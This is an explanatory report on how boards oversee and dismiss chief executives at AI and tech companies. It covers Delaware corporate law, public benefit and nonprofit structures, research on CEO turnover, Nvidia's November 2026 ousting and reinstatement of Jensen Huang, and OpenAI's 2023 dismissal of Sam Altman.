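# Board oversight of AI company chief executives: the power to hire and fire, and what weakens it

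## What a board of directors does and where its power over the chief executive comes from

A board of directors is the group of people with legal authority over a company. The board appoints the chief executive, who runs the company day to day, and it monitors that person's work and can dismiss them. In a large company, most directors serve part-time and have careers elsewhere. The chief executive usually sits on the board too, with one vote among perhaps ten.

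Shareholders own an ordinary company and elect its directors. The directors appoint the chief executive, who hires the managers and makes the daily decisions. The directors can replace a chief executive who performs badly, and if they tolerate the poor performance, the shareholders can vote them out. Shareholders cannot replace the chief executive themselves, so they have to persuade the directors to act or elect different directors.

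The chief executive of an AI company has a large say in which systems to build, how much to test them and when to release them. The board is usually the only body inside the company that can overrule the chief executive. How well this works became a public question in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later. OpenAI, its rival Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) and Google's parent company, Alphabet, all depart in some way from the standard rules for how boards oversee chief executives.

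### The board's authority in law

In the United States, the states write most company law, and a company can choose which state's law governs its internal affairs, wherever its offices are. Delaware is the usual choice. Nearly 70% of Fortune 500 companies had their legal home there in May 2026, according to KSAT's *Companies moving their legal homes to Texas is good PR* (2026). Anthropic is a Delaware company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, but SpaceX is a Texas corporation, according to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026).

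Under the central rule, Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a corporation's business and affairs "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the statute or the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. Other states have an equivalent rule, according to the online law textbook Open Casebook. The words "or under the direction of" matter in practice because very few boards manage anything themselves. They delegate management to officers and keep the power to choose those officers. In *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc*, a ruling of Delaware's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, Laster (2024) repeated a common saying among company lawyers that "a board's most important task is to hire, monitor, and fire the CEO."

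Under Section 142, officers are chosen and hold office as the bylaws (the company's internal rules) prescribe or as the board determines, and an officer's term can end at any time by resignation or removal. The section doesn't list permitted grounds for removal, so a board does not have to prove misconduct, but it does have to follow its own procedure. A majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, unless the charter or bylaws set a higher bar. On a nine-member board, five directors can hold a meeting and three of them can carry the vote. Directors can also act in writing without meeting, but only if all of them consent, so a board has to meet to dismiss an officer who is also a director and objects.

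Delaware courts have repeatedly considered whether a board must warn a chief executive before removing them. In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corp* (2014), directors ousted a chief executive who held voting control of the company, without telling him that his removal was on the agenda. He sued and lost. Justice Jacobs, writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, held that such a removal was "at most, voidable", so a chief executive who appears to accept it, or waits too long to object, loses the right to undo it. Some older cases had suggested that directors must give notice to a chief executive who could use their own governance rights to block the removal. A 2026 ruling gave boards more freedom, finding that those cases went too far if they imposed such a duty in every case, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The directors in that dispute had heard from two independent sources that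 a walkout was being planned, and the court considered their decision to act rational.

Shareholders can remove directors, but not the chief executive. Under Section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. Two exceptions matter for AI companies. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can remove them only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. And if the charter gives one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, only that class can remove those directors without cause. A company can use such a class to let a founder, a trust or a foundation choose directors.

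Shareholders cannot use the bylaws to bypass the board. Laster recounts an earlier case, *Gorman*, in which the court struck down a bylaw that let shareholders remove the chief executive themselves. The dispute in *Wagner* concerned a contract between an insurance business and its founder, Lowry Baldwin. The board needed his written approval to hire, dismiss or replace the chief executive, who was his son Trevor, until the founder's group held less than 10% of the shares. Laster held the veto invalid because it obliged the board to keep Trevor Baldwin in office for as long as his father wished.

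That protection is weaker now because Delaware's legislators added Section 122(18) to the Delaware Code. The section lets a company sign contracts with its shareholders "notwithstanding § 141(a)" and agree in them not to take specified actions. It clearly authorizes a broad range of such terms in agreements made after August 1, 2024, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*. Laster had also found that the Baldwin veto breached Section 142, which the new provision does not mention by name, so a veto over dismissal may still be open to challenge. But a board's power over the chief executive is best thought of as a default that a company can partly bargain away.

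### Duties, and how little the courts interfere

Directors owe the company fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. Delaware's guide, *The Delaware Way*, describes two. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, without regard to their personal interests. This duty includes oversight, so directors must make good-faith efforts to ensure that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. Courts find a breach of care only when directors were grossly negligent, and a charter can shield directors from paying damages for such a breach, but not for disloyalty.

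Decisions to hire and fire executives fall under the business judgment rule. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest, and they act in good faith and with due care, a court will not second-guess the decision, even if it turns out badly. The rule protects a board that dismisses a successful chief executive for reasons outsiders find unconvincing, as well as a board that considers the matter properly and keeps a poor one. The threat of legal liability therefore has little influence on directors either way, and other pressures decide most cases.

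Shareholders who think the directors have breached a duty can bring a derivative suit, a suit on the company's behalf. Their right to do so depends partly on the state where the company is incorporated. A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026) reports that Texas lets companies bar such suits by anyone holding less than a set share of the stock, up to 3%, and that SpaceX has adopted the 3% threshold. It also reports that, in the first serious test of the Texas law, a federal court dismissed a suit against the directors of Southwest Airlines by an investor who owned 100 shares.

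### Tools short of dismissal

Boards also have less drastic powers than dismissal. They set the chief executive's salary and stock awards, and can make part of the pay depend on targets they choose. They also approve major decisions. The law requires a board vote on some of these, such as mergers, and a board can pass a resolution requiring its approval for others, such as contracts above a certain size. An AI company's board could do the same for the release of a new model.

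Boards do much of this work in committees. Under Section 141(c), a committee of even one director can exercise nearly all the powers of the full board, though it cannot change the bylaws or approve matters on which the statute requires a shareholder vote. Large listed companies normally have separate committees of independent directors for auditing the accounts, setting executives' pay and nominating directors. Independent directors are not employees and have no tie to the company or its chief executive that would compromise their judgment.

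Committees matter most when the chief executive has a personal stake in the decision, as when the company does business with another firm that the chief executive owns. If two or more disinterested directors approve such a deal on full information, in good faith and without gross negligence, Section 144 generally protects it from challenge. A 2025 amendment extended this protection to deals with a controlling shareholder, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendment on February 27, 2026, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026). To be protected, buyouts that take a company private also need a vote of the disinterested shareholders. These rules make it very important that the directors on the committee really are disinterested.

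A board can also open an internal inquiry. Typically, a few directors with no involvement in the matter hire an outside law firm, which interviews employees, reads emails and reports back to them. An inquiry is slow and can leak, but it is one of the few ways directors can learn about the chief executive from someone else. Like the board's other tools, it depends on the power of dismissal, because managers would have little reason to cooperate if they knew the board could never remove their boss.

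### Nonprofit boards

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and nonprofits have no shareholders to elect the board. Delaware nonprofits are usually nonstock corporations, and Section 141(j) applies the ordinary rules on boards to them, with "members" in place of shareholders. Many nonprofits have no members other than the directors, who then choose their own successors. Lawyers call such a board self-perpetuating. Its directors owe their fiduciary duty to the organisation's mission.

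In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) define accountability as the power to replace someone. By that measure, a self-perpetuating board is accountable to nobody, and they call people in this position "agents without principals". The remaining check is the state attorney general, who enforces charity law on the public's behalf and can go to court if directors misuse a nonprofit's assets. OpenAI answers to two attorneys general, in Delaware and California. Fried and Reiter say this is why the company found it hard to curb its guardians' power when it tried in 2025. But an attorney general does not elect the directors and has no ordinary role in choosing the chief executive.

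No shareholder can remove a nonprofit's directors for dismissing a popular chief executive, but the directors also have no voters whose support they can cite when others dispute the decision.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI's operating company, are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form between the two. A PBC is a for-profit company with shareholders and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware created the form in 2013 and made conversion easier in 2020.

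Directors of a conventional Delaware company can consider other people's interests only so far as this serves the shareholders financially, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. Under Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public purpose. The section doesn't rank the three. A PBC board could therefore dismiss a chief executive for endangering the public purpose even if keeping that person would make the shareholders richer, though it could also weigh the same facts and keep the chief executive.

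The first ruling on the duties of PBC directors gave boards wide latitude in striking the balance. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case, *Drakes Landing*, which was decided on July 29, 2026. A private PBC short of money had accepted convertible debt from two existing investors, and conversion would raise their holding from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Other shareholders complained that the committee of directors behind the deal had not properly tested the market. In a conventional company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court held that PBC directors must balance competing interests instead, and dismissed the claims. It relied on a provision of Section 365 that protects any balancing decision that is informed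 and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it.

Directors owe no duty to the people the purpose is meant to benefit, and only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, that is $10 billion of stock. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, $2 million of stock is enough. The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose. PBC status doesn't change who elects the directors, so on its own it gives a board more reasons to act against a chief executive but doesn't make the board more independent.

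### Four conditions for a working check

Statutes clearly give the board the power to dismiss the chief executive, but whether directors can use it depends on four conditions that the law does little to ensure.

Directors have to know what the chief executive is doing, but they see the company largely through reports that its officers prepare. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on such reports in good faith. *The Delaware Way* adds that directors should read management's information critically and "not accept it blindly", but critical reading does not reveal what a report leaves out.

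Directors must not owe their seats to the chief executive they are judging. A founder with supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones, can choose the directors. Elon Musk, for example, has enough votes to elect SpaceX's entire board, according to the company's *S-1/A*, the registration document for its share offering.

Directors have to be able to withstand the consequences of a dismissal, for the company and for themselves. Some of those consequences can be set by contract. *Delaware Chancery Decision Finds CEO Employment Agreement was a Stockholder Agreement* (Ervine, 2026) describes the employment agreement of Joe Kiani, the founder of the medical technology company Masimo. If he lost his title as chairman or control of the board changed, he was entitled to $35 million plus stock units equal to about 5% of the company. Removing him for cause required the votes of 75%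 of the board. Masimo asked a Delaware court to strike down the agreement, but in April 2026 the court sent the case to California, as the agreement required. At an AI company, the greater harm may be the loss of researchers or a funding round, which can happen without any contract term.

A board's power over the chief executive also depends on other people accepting its decisions. A board can dismiss a chief executive by majority vote, but it cannot make employees stay, investors provide money or business partners keep supplying the company under someone else. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but by the end of the episode all but one of them had left the board.

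## How boards replace chief executives, and how rarely they do it

Few boards dismiss a chief executive as suddenly as OpenAI's did in 2023. Directors usually deliberate for weeks or months, negotiate terms with the departing chief executive, and then announce a resignation. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the chief executive wanted to go, so researchers who count dismissals often have to infer which departures were forced.

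### The steps of a dismissal

A board usually begins to doubt a chief executive after a warning sign, such as profits falling behind competitors', the company missing its own forecasts, senior managers leaving, or an employee complaining about the chief executive's conduct. Starbucks had several such signs before it replaced Laxman Narasimhan in August 2024, according to *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), a study by exechange, a research firm that tracks chief executives' departures. The share price had fallen more than 20% during his 17 months in the job, the company had cut its financial forecast twice that year, and two activist investors (funds that buy shares in order to press for changes) were pushing for action.

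Directors then need to talk without the chief executive in the room. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both require listed companies to hold regular sessions for directors from outside management, so independent directors can compare doubts without calling an unusual meeting that would alert everyone. The executive search firm Spencer Stuart advises boards to agree in advance on how they will judge performance, using more than financial results, and to evaluate the chief executive regularly. Its *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) also urges boards to move quickly once concerns arise, either to replace the chief executive or to recommit to the existing plan.

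Independent directors who are considering replacing a chief executive normally hire their own law firm, because the company's general counsel reports to the chief executive. The outside lawyers read the employment contract, check what notice the bylaws require and advise on what the company must disclose. If the concern is misconduct, they may also investigate it.

Before the board votes to remove the chief executive, it needs someone who can take over immediately, often the finance chief, another senior manager or a director. Starbucks announced Narasimhan's departure and the hiring of Brian Niccol from the restaurant chain Chipotle on the same day, but its finance chief still had to run the company until Niccol started in September. In 2025, 19 new chief executives in the S&P 1500, an index of large, mid-sized and small US companies, came from their company's own board. That was the most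 since 2020, and Spencer Stuart takes it as a sign that some companies had no successor ready.

The terms of departure depend largely on the employment contract, which typically lists grounds for dismissal "for cause", such as fraud, embezzlement or breaking the company's code of conduct. A chief executive dismissed for cause usually loses severance pay too, and so has strong reason to sue. Boards therefore rarely dismiss for cause except in the most blatant cases, according to exechange. More often they dismiss the chief executive without cause or accept a resignation, and pay severance in return for help with the handover and a promise not to sue.

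A listed US company must report a chief executive's departure and its date to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, within four business days, but it doesn't have to give the reason. If the chief executive also leaves the board because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must briefly describe the disagreement. Starbucks announced that Narasimhan was "stepping down". A day later, in its SEC filing, it called the departure a termination without cause and denied any disagreement. Companies gave no reason for about 31% of the departures that exechange studied between 2017 and 2025.

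If no permanent successor is ready, a committee of directors usually hires a search firm and interviews candidates from inside and outside the company. S&P 1500 companies hired 40% of their new chief executives from outside in 2025, according to Spencer Stuart. During the search, supporters can campaign for the former chief executive's return, as happened at Nvidia in November 2026.

### How often boards force chief executives out

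Forced turnover happens when a board dismisses a chief executive or pressures them into leaving. Estimates of how common it is vary widely, mostly because researchers define and detect it differently.

Counts of firings are lowest when they rely on companies' own explanations. Fortune (2024) listed 551 chief executives who had "stepped down" that year and 496 who had left without a stated reason, but only five whom companies described as terminated and six who had cited differences with the board. Terminations were also rare in June 2026, when US employers, including nonprofits and government bodies, announced 138 departures. Only two were terminations and four involved allegations of professional misconduct, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June CEO exits ease to 138* (2026). The firm, which helps people who have lost their jobs find new ones, counted 920 departures in the first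 half of the year, 26% fewer than a year earlier. O'Kelley and Combe's *Global CEO Turnover Index* reports that 101 chief executives of companies in the world's largest stock indices left in the same half-year, the fewest in nine years of records kept by the search firm Russell Reynolds Associates.

exechange tries to look behind the official wording. It scores each departure from the Russell 3000, an index of the 3,000 largest listed US companies, on nine signs of pressure, including short notice, an unclear reason, a weak share price and lukewarm praise from the board. An openly forced exit scores 10, and exechange classes any score of 8 or more as forced. By this measure, boards forced out 39.8% of the chief executives who left in 2025 and a record 41.6% in 2024, up from 18.7% in 2017.

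Those percentages are shares of departures, not of all chief executives. The 2024 figure represents 134 people, or about 4.5% of the chief executives in the index. A poor share price raises exechange's score, so its data cannot show whether poor performance leads boards to act.

Academic researchers have mostly identified forced departures using a rule the economist Robert Parrino devised in 1997. It counts a departure as forced if the press reported that the board pushed the chief executive out. It also counts most unexplained departures of people under 60, unless they announced their retirement at least six months ahead. A 62-year-old who officially retires after two terrible years therefore counts as having left voluntarily if the press reported no pressure.

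Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, estimated how many departures would not have happened if the company had been doing well, so they did not have to guess who was fired. Their sample covers S&P 1500 companies from 1993 to 2011, with 2,727 departures in 23,399 years of service by chief executives. They measured performance by share returns relative to the company's industry, mainly over three years.

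In the best-performing tenth of cases, 7.7% of chief executives left each year. The method assumes that they left for reasons unrelated to performance, such as age. In the worst-performing tenth, 18.7% left. Some of them would have left anyway, so Jenter and Lewellen divide the difference between the two rates by the share who would otherwise have stayed. The result, (18.7 − 7.7) ÷ (100 − 7.7), or about 12%, is the yearly chance that a chief executive in the worst tenth left because of poor results.

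Across all companies, an average of 4.4% of chief executives left each year because of poor performance, about 38% of the total departure rate of 11.7%. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even in the best-performing tenth, gives 6.4% a year, or 55% of the total. Under Parrino's rule, applied to nearly the same companies, forced departures were only 2.8% a year.

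These findings suggest that chief executives leave because of poor performance more often than the older research found. The estimate includes those who quit on their own, so it doesn't show how often directors forced them out. Jenter and Lewellen argue that this distinction matters little for the company, since a bad match ends either way. It matters more for judging whether a board can act as a check, because some of these departures needed no action from the directors. But counts of forced turnover probably understate how active boards are, because both sides usually want a dismissal to look voluntary.

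In more recent data, the link with performance varies from year to year. In 2024, 45% of the Russell 3000 companies that changed chief executives were in the bottom quarter for shareholder returns, according to *CEO Succession Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024). The gap narrowed among S&P 500 companies in 2025, when 14% of those in the bottom quarter and 12% of the rest changed chief executives, according to *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (The Conference Board, 2025). These figures include planned retirements.

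### Founders

Founders run or control several of the leading AI companies, and Jenter and Lewellen tested whether founders are harder to remove. They counted chief executives as founders if they held the job when the company first appeared in the main stock market databases. Under Parrino's rule, boards forced out 2.5% of founders a year and 3.1% of other chief executives, a difference just short of statistical significance. Founders were slightly more likely to leave because of poor results (7.9% against 6.9%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

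Founders and other chief executives differed most clearly in departures unrelated to performance, which ran at 3.4% a year for founders and 6.3% for everyone else. Jenter and Lewellen suggest that founders may rarely retire while things are going well, or that boards may find it difficult to force them out for anything except a bad share price. If the second explanation is right, directors worried about a founder's honesty or attitude to safety would struggle to remove that founder while the company's shares are soaring. The test does not separate founders who control the votes from those who don't, so it probably understates how secure a controlling founder is.

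### What a dismissal costs

Dismissals could be rare because most chief executives are good, because replacing them is expensive, or because directors are reluctant for reasons of their own. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), Lucian Taylor, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tried to separate these explanations. He built a model of a board that cannot observe a chief executive's ability directly. The board learns about it from profits and other information, and each year it decides whether to keep the chief executive or hire a new one of uncertain ability. Taylor then calculated how costly a dismissal would have to seem to directors for the model to match the low rate of actual dismissals.

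The average board behaved as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. Less than half of this was a real cost to shareholders. The rest reflected entrenchment, a chief executive's ability to stay in office when replacement would serve the company better. Taylor estimated that shareholder value would be 3% higher without entrenchment, other things being equal.

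*The Cost of Entrenchment* (The Fiscal Times, 2011), a later account based on an interview with Taylor, gives larger figures. Boards acted as if a dismissal cost about $1.3 billion. About $300 million of that was the real cost of severance pay, search fees and the disruption of replacing much of the senior team. The other $1 billion represented burdens that directors felt and shareholders did not, such as the stress of the process or the loss of a friend and business ally. The $200 million in the paper is a minimum, so the two accounts are consistent, but the gap between them shows how uncertain the dollar amounts are.

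In Taylor's sample of large US companies from 1970 to 2006, boards dismissed about 2% of chief executives a year. In Taylor's model, removing entrenchment raises that rate to 13%, which is higher than the 11.7% of chief executives who left for any reason, including retirement, in Jenter and Lewellen's sample. The comparison is rough because the periods and companies differ, but it suggests that 13% is a high standard to hold boards to.

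Taylor's estimate of the cost would also be too high if many retirements were really dismissals, because it is based on the low number of recorded dismissals. The model assumes that a chief executive's ability never changes, in which case directors should give old results as much weight as new ones. But Jenter and Lewellen found that boards gave results from three years earlier about a third of the weight they gave the previous year's, and mostly ignored anything older.

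Taylor's results also differ by company size, with an estimated cost of entrenchment close to zero among the larger half of the S&P 500. He suggests that directors of very large companies have public reputations to protect and are more willing to act when times are hard. His study therefore gives little support to the view that boards of giant companies are too timid, although his data end in 2006.

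The real cost of replacing a chief executive may also be higher than Taylor estimates. Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, puts it at 20% of the typical company's annual earnings. Because of this cost, many companies keep chief executives who do not suit them, and Nickerson estimates that the total effect lowers the typical company's value by 4.8%.

Even real entrenchment could make sense for shareholders. A talented candidate may refuse the job without some security, and shareholders might accept a friendly board to hire that person. Taylor points out that his model covers only the harm after the hiring, so he cannot use it to determine how much security would be best overall.

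### A worked example

Suppose a company is worth $40 billion, and its directors think there is a 60% chance that the chief executive is weak. A typical successor would add $2 billion to the company's value if the directors are right and reduce it by $1 billion if they are wrong. The expected gain from replacing the chief executive is 0.6 × $2 billion − 0.4 × $1 billion, or $800 million.

With Taylor's larger figures, disruption costs $300 million, and shareholders would gain $500 million on average from a dismissal after that cost. But the directors act as if disruption cost $1.3 billion. They see the dismissal as a $500 million loss, so they keep a chief executive whom shareholders would want to replace.

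The perceived cost also raises how certain the directors need to be. If p is the probability that the chief executive is weak, the expected gain in billions of dollars is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. This exceeds the real cost of $0.3 billion once p passes 43%, but it exceeds the perceived cost of $1.3 billion only once p passes 77%. Between those two probabilities, the directors wait for more evidence, and because most of it comes from the chief executive's own staff, they may wait for years.

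Now suppose that many of the company's best researchers would leave with the chief executive, which raises the real cost to $2 billion. The expected gain can never exceed $2 billion, even if the directors are completely certain, so a dismissal never pays. The directors are weighing the cost correctly, not protecting a friend, and the chief executive is safe because the staff would follow. Preparing a successor whom the staff respect is one of the few ways a board can lower that cost in advance.

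The example includes only financial effects. The directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh harm to outsiders, so they could justify a dismissal with less certainty.

### Nvidia, November 2026

Nvidia is the dominant supplier of AI chips. Jensen Huang co-founded the company in 1993 and has led it ever since. He does not control a majority of its votes, so he could not remove its directors on his own if they acted against him.

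In early November 2026, press reports alleged that Jensen Huang had had affairs with a senior Nvidia executive who reported to him and with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips. US officials suspect Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence. The board opened an independent investigation on November 8 and said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised, according to Beebom's *NVIDIA President Jensen Huang Resigns, Board Names Interim CEO* (2026). Jensen Huang admitted to staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife.

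According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation*, a person familiar with the matter told reporters that the directors then met to discuss whether to remove Huang. On November 12 he resigned as chief executive, president and director. The board made the finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive, appointed Harvey Jones as its first chair and began searching for a permanent successor. The board completed most of the steps of an ordinary dismissal in four days.

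National Herald's *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang resigns, CFO Colette Kress named interim CEO* reported that Nvidia gave no reason for the resignation. Other outlets wrote that the company had ousted him. Because Huang is 63, Parrino's rule would count his departure as forced or voluntary depending entirely on which account a researcher accepted.

On November 17, Jones told investors that the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". Six days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to Beebom's *Jensen Huang Returns as NVIDIA CEO in Surprise U-Turn* (2026). By November 16, more than 180,000 people had signed a petition for his return, including thousands who identified themselves as employees or shareholders, according to Qazinform's *Jensen Huang returns to helm Nvidia as president and CEO* (2026). President Donald Trump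 said on November 16 that he "would not mind" seeing Huang reinstated, and repeated his support on November 20.

The board gave three reasons for reinstating Huang. After a series of meetings with him, it was satisfied with his candor and ability to lead. It believed his return was in the interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers. It had also received input from "senior levels of the United States government", which made it confident that his return posed no national security risk. Nvidia did not name the officials, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026) noted. Trump wrote that the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but the attorney general had made no formal statement.

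It is unclear how much the government influenced the vote. The board mentioned officials' input only on national security. Reuters reported in *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*, published by The Straits Times, that Trump had pressed the board to reinstate Huang. Huang testified that Trump had called him twice after he resigned, to ask about his family, and that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return for helping him. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that Nvidia had given $25 million towards a White House ballroom shortly before the administration allowed sales of its H200 chips to some Chinese buyers. She did not show that the gift had affected either decision.

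Nvidia's board kept its chair and strengthened its oversight when it reinstated its chief executive, unlike OpenAI's board in 2023. The independent committee's investigation continued. A new committee of only independent directors now oversees export controls and national security, and a new chief compliance officer will report to the directors' governance committee, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

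On December 3, Huang testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee. He said that his sexual relationship with Alice Huang had lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, that he had also had an affair with a senior Nvidia executive, and that he had not volunteered this information to the board. He also said he believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. A year earlier he had told Bloomberg that there was no evidence of any such diversion.

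The more serious allegations remain unproven. US officials suspect that Alice Huang has links to Chinese intelligence and are investigating whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies evade export controls. China and Megaspeed deny the allegations, and US agencies have not determined whether Alice Huang passed on any information, according to 1news.az's *Senators grill Jensen Huang*. Jensen Huang denied giving her sensitive information and said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them.

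What Huang knew about Megaspeed, and when, is also disputed. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, during the affair. Huang testified that he found out "sometime later" but could not recall when, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Teter had testified to two House committees the day before, and lawmakers said he contradicted Huang, as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported. That session was closed, so the public has only the lawmakers' account.

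For oversight, the most important admission is that Huang had not told the board about the affairs. Directors could not have judged the conflict of interest in his relationship with a major customer's executive if they did not know about it. They later found that he had been candid, but they based that finding on meetings held after the press had exposed the relationship.

The reversal also fits a pattern in Jenter and Lewellen's data. They followed 412 chief executives who were in office when a period of corporate misconduct ended, mostly involving accounts, securities fraud claims or manipulated stock options. About 21% of them left each year over the following five years, against 12% in other years. But misconduct made no significant difference when performance was very strong, and Jenter and Lewellen conclude that boards seem willing to forgive it then. Few chief executives have had a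 stronger record than Huang, though extramarital affairs are a different kind of misconduct and one case proves little.

Investors reacted as if his departure was very costly. Nvidia's shares fell more than 10% before the market opened on November 12, a loss of about $400 billion for a company worth about $4 trillion, and over a thousand times Taylor's estimate of the real cost of an average dismissal. The shares jumped more than 25% in early trading on the day he returned. Those movements also reflected worries about export controls and the investigations, which his return did not settle. By the day of the Senate hearing, the shares were more than a quarter below their level a month earlier, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*.

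The board's investigation was still open in early December 2026. The directors have already told investors that Huang is the right person to lead the company, but if the investigation finds that he misled the board, they will have to decide again whether to dismiss him.

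## Why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board announced that Sam Altman would leave as chief executive and as a director. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would run the company until the board found a permanent successor. Without giving examples, the board said it had concluded after "a deliberative review process" that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job (OpenAI, 2023).

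Most of what the public knows about the board's reasons emerged later. The law firm WilmerHale completed a review of the episode for OpenAI in March 2024. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, sued Altman and the company. His case, *Musk v. Altman*, produced sworn depositions and a three-week trial in spring 2026, where former directors and executives described how they had come to distrust Altman.

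### A nonprofit in control of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that broadly matches or exceeds human abilities, benefits all of humanity. Donations soon fell far short of the cost of computing power. By Altman's account, reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk stopped donating $5 million a quarter after the other founders refused him control of a planned for-profit arm. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman then raised about $50 million from charitable donors, but they needed hundreds of millions, and later billions.

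In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could raise money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that they could lose everything and advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft later invested $13 billion.

The nonprofit's board governed the whole group, and investors had no vote on who sat on it. Most of the directors were independent and held no shares in OpenAI. Fried and Reiter call such directors mission guardians. The directors could in principle make a decision that cost investors everything, if the mission required it.

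Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in November 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's 2019 structure because it would help the company resist pressure from investors. But it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The structure protected the directors from investors, but they still relied on Altman and his staff to learn what the company was doing.

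### The six directors

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The independent directors were McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

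Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the dismissal but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Several directors then left in quick succession, for different reasons, which shrank the board and changed its balance. If OpenAI had filled the empty seats promptly, the four directors who dismissed Altman might not have been a majority.

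Under Delaware's default rules, a board of six needs four directors for a quorum, so the three independent directors could not hold a valid meeting without one of the insiders. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to help, which left Sutskever. He became both a main witness against Altman and one of the four directors who decided to dismiss him.

### How the directors built their case

The complaints came from executives who worked closely with Altman. Murati had first taken hers to Altman himself. In a document dated September 30, 2022, she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing "chaos and churn", and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). At that stage she was complaining about his management, not accusing him of lying to the board.

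Toner testified that the process leading to Altman's dismissal started when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about him. The independent directors spoke with Sutskever, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots to support his claims. Sutskever prepared a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He told the lawyers he thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman.

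Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had strengthened the board's own concerns about deceit, resistance to oversight and manipulation of the board's processes.

Some of Sutskever's examples concerned honesty and others ordinary management. He wrote that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run, which he considered lying. He also faulted Altman for not giving a clear answer when Dario Amodei, a research leader who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Altman should have refused. A board would normally deal with that kind of indecision in a performance review.

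Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in an email that disappeared after being read, because he feared it would leak. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he had not sent it to Altman, Sutskever said that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

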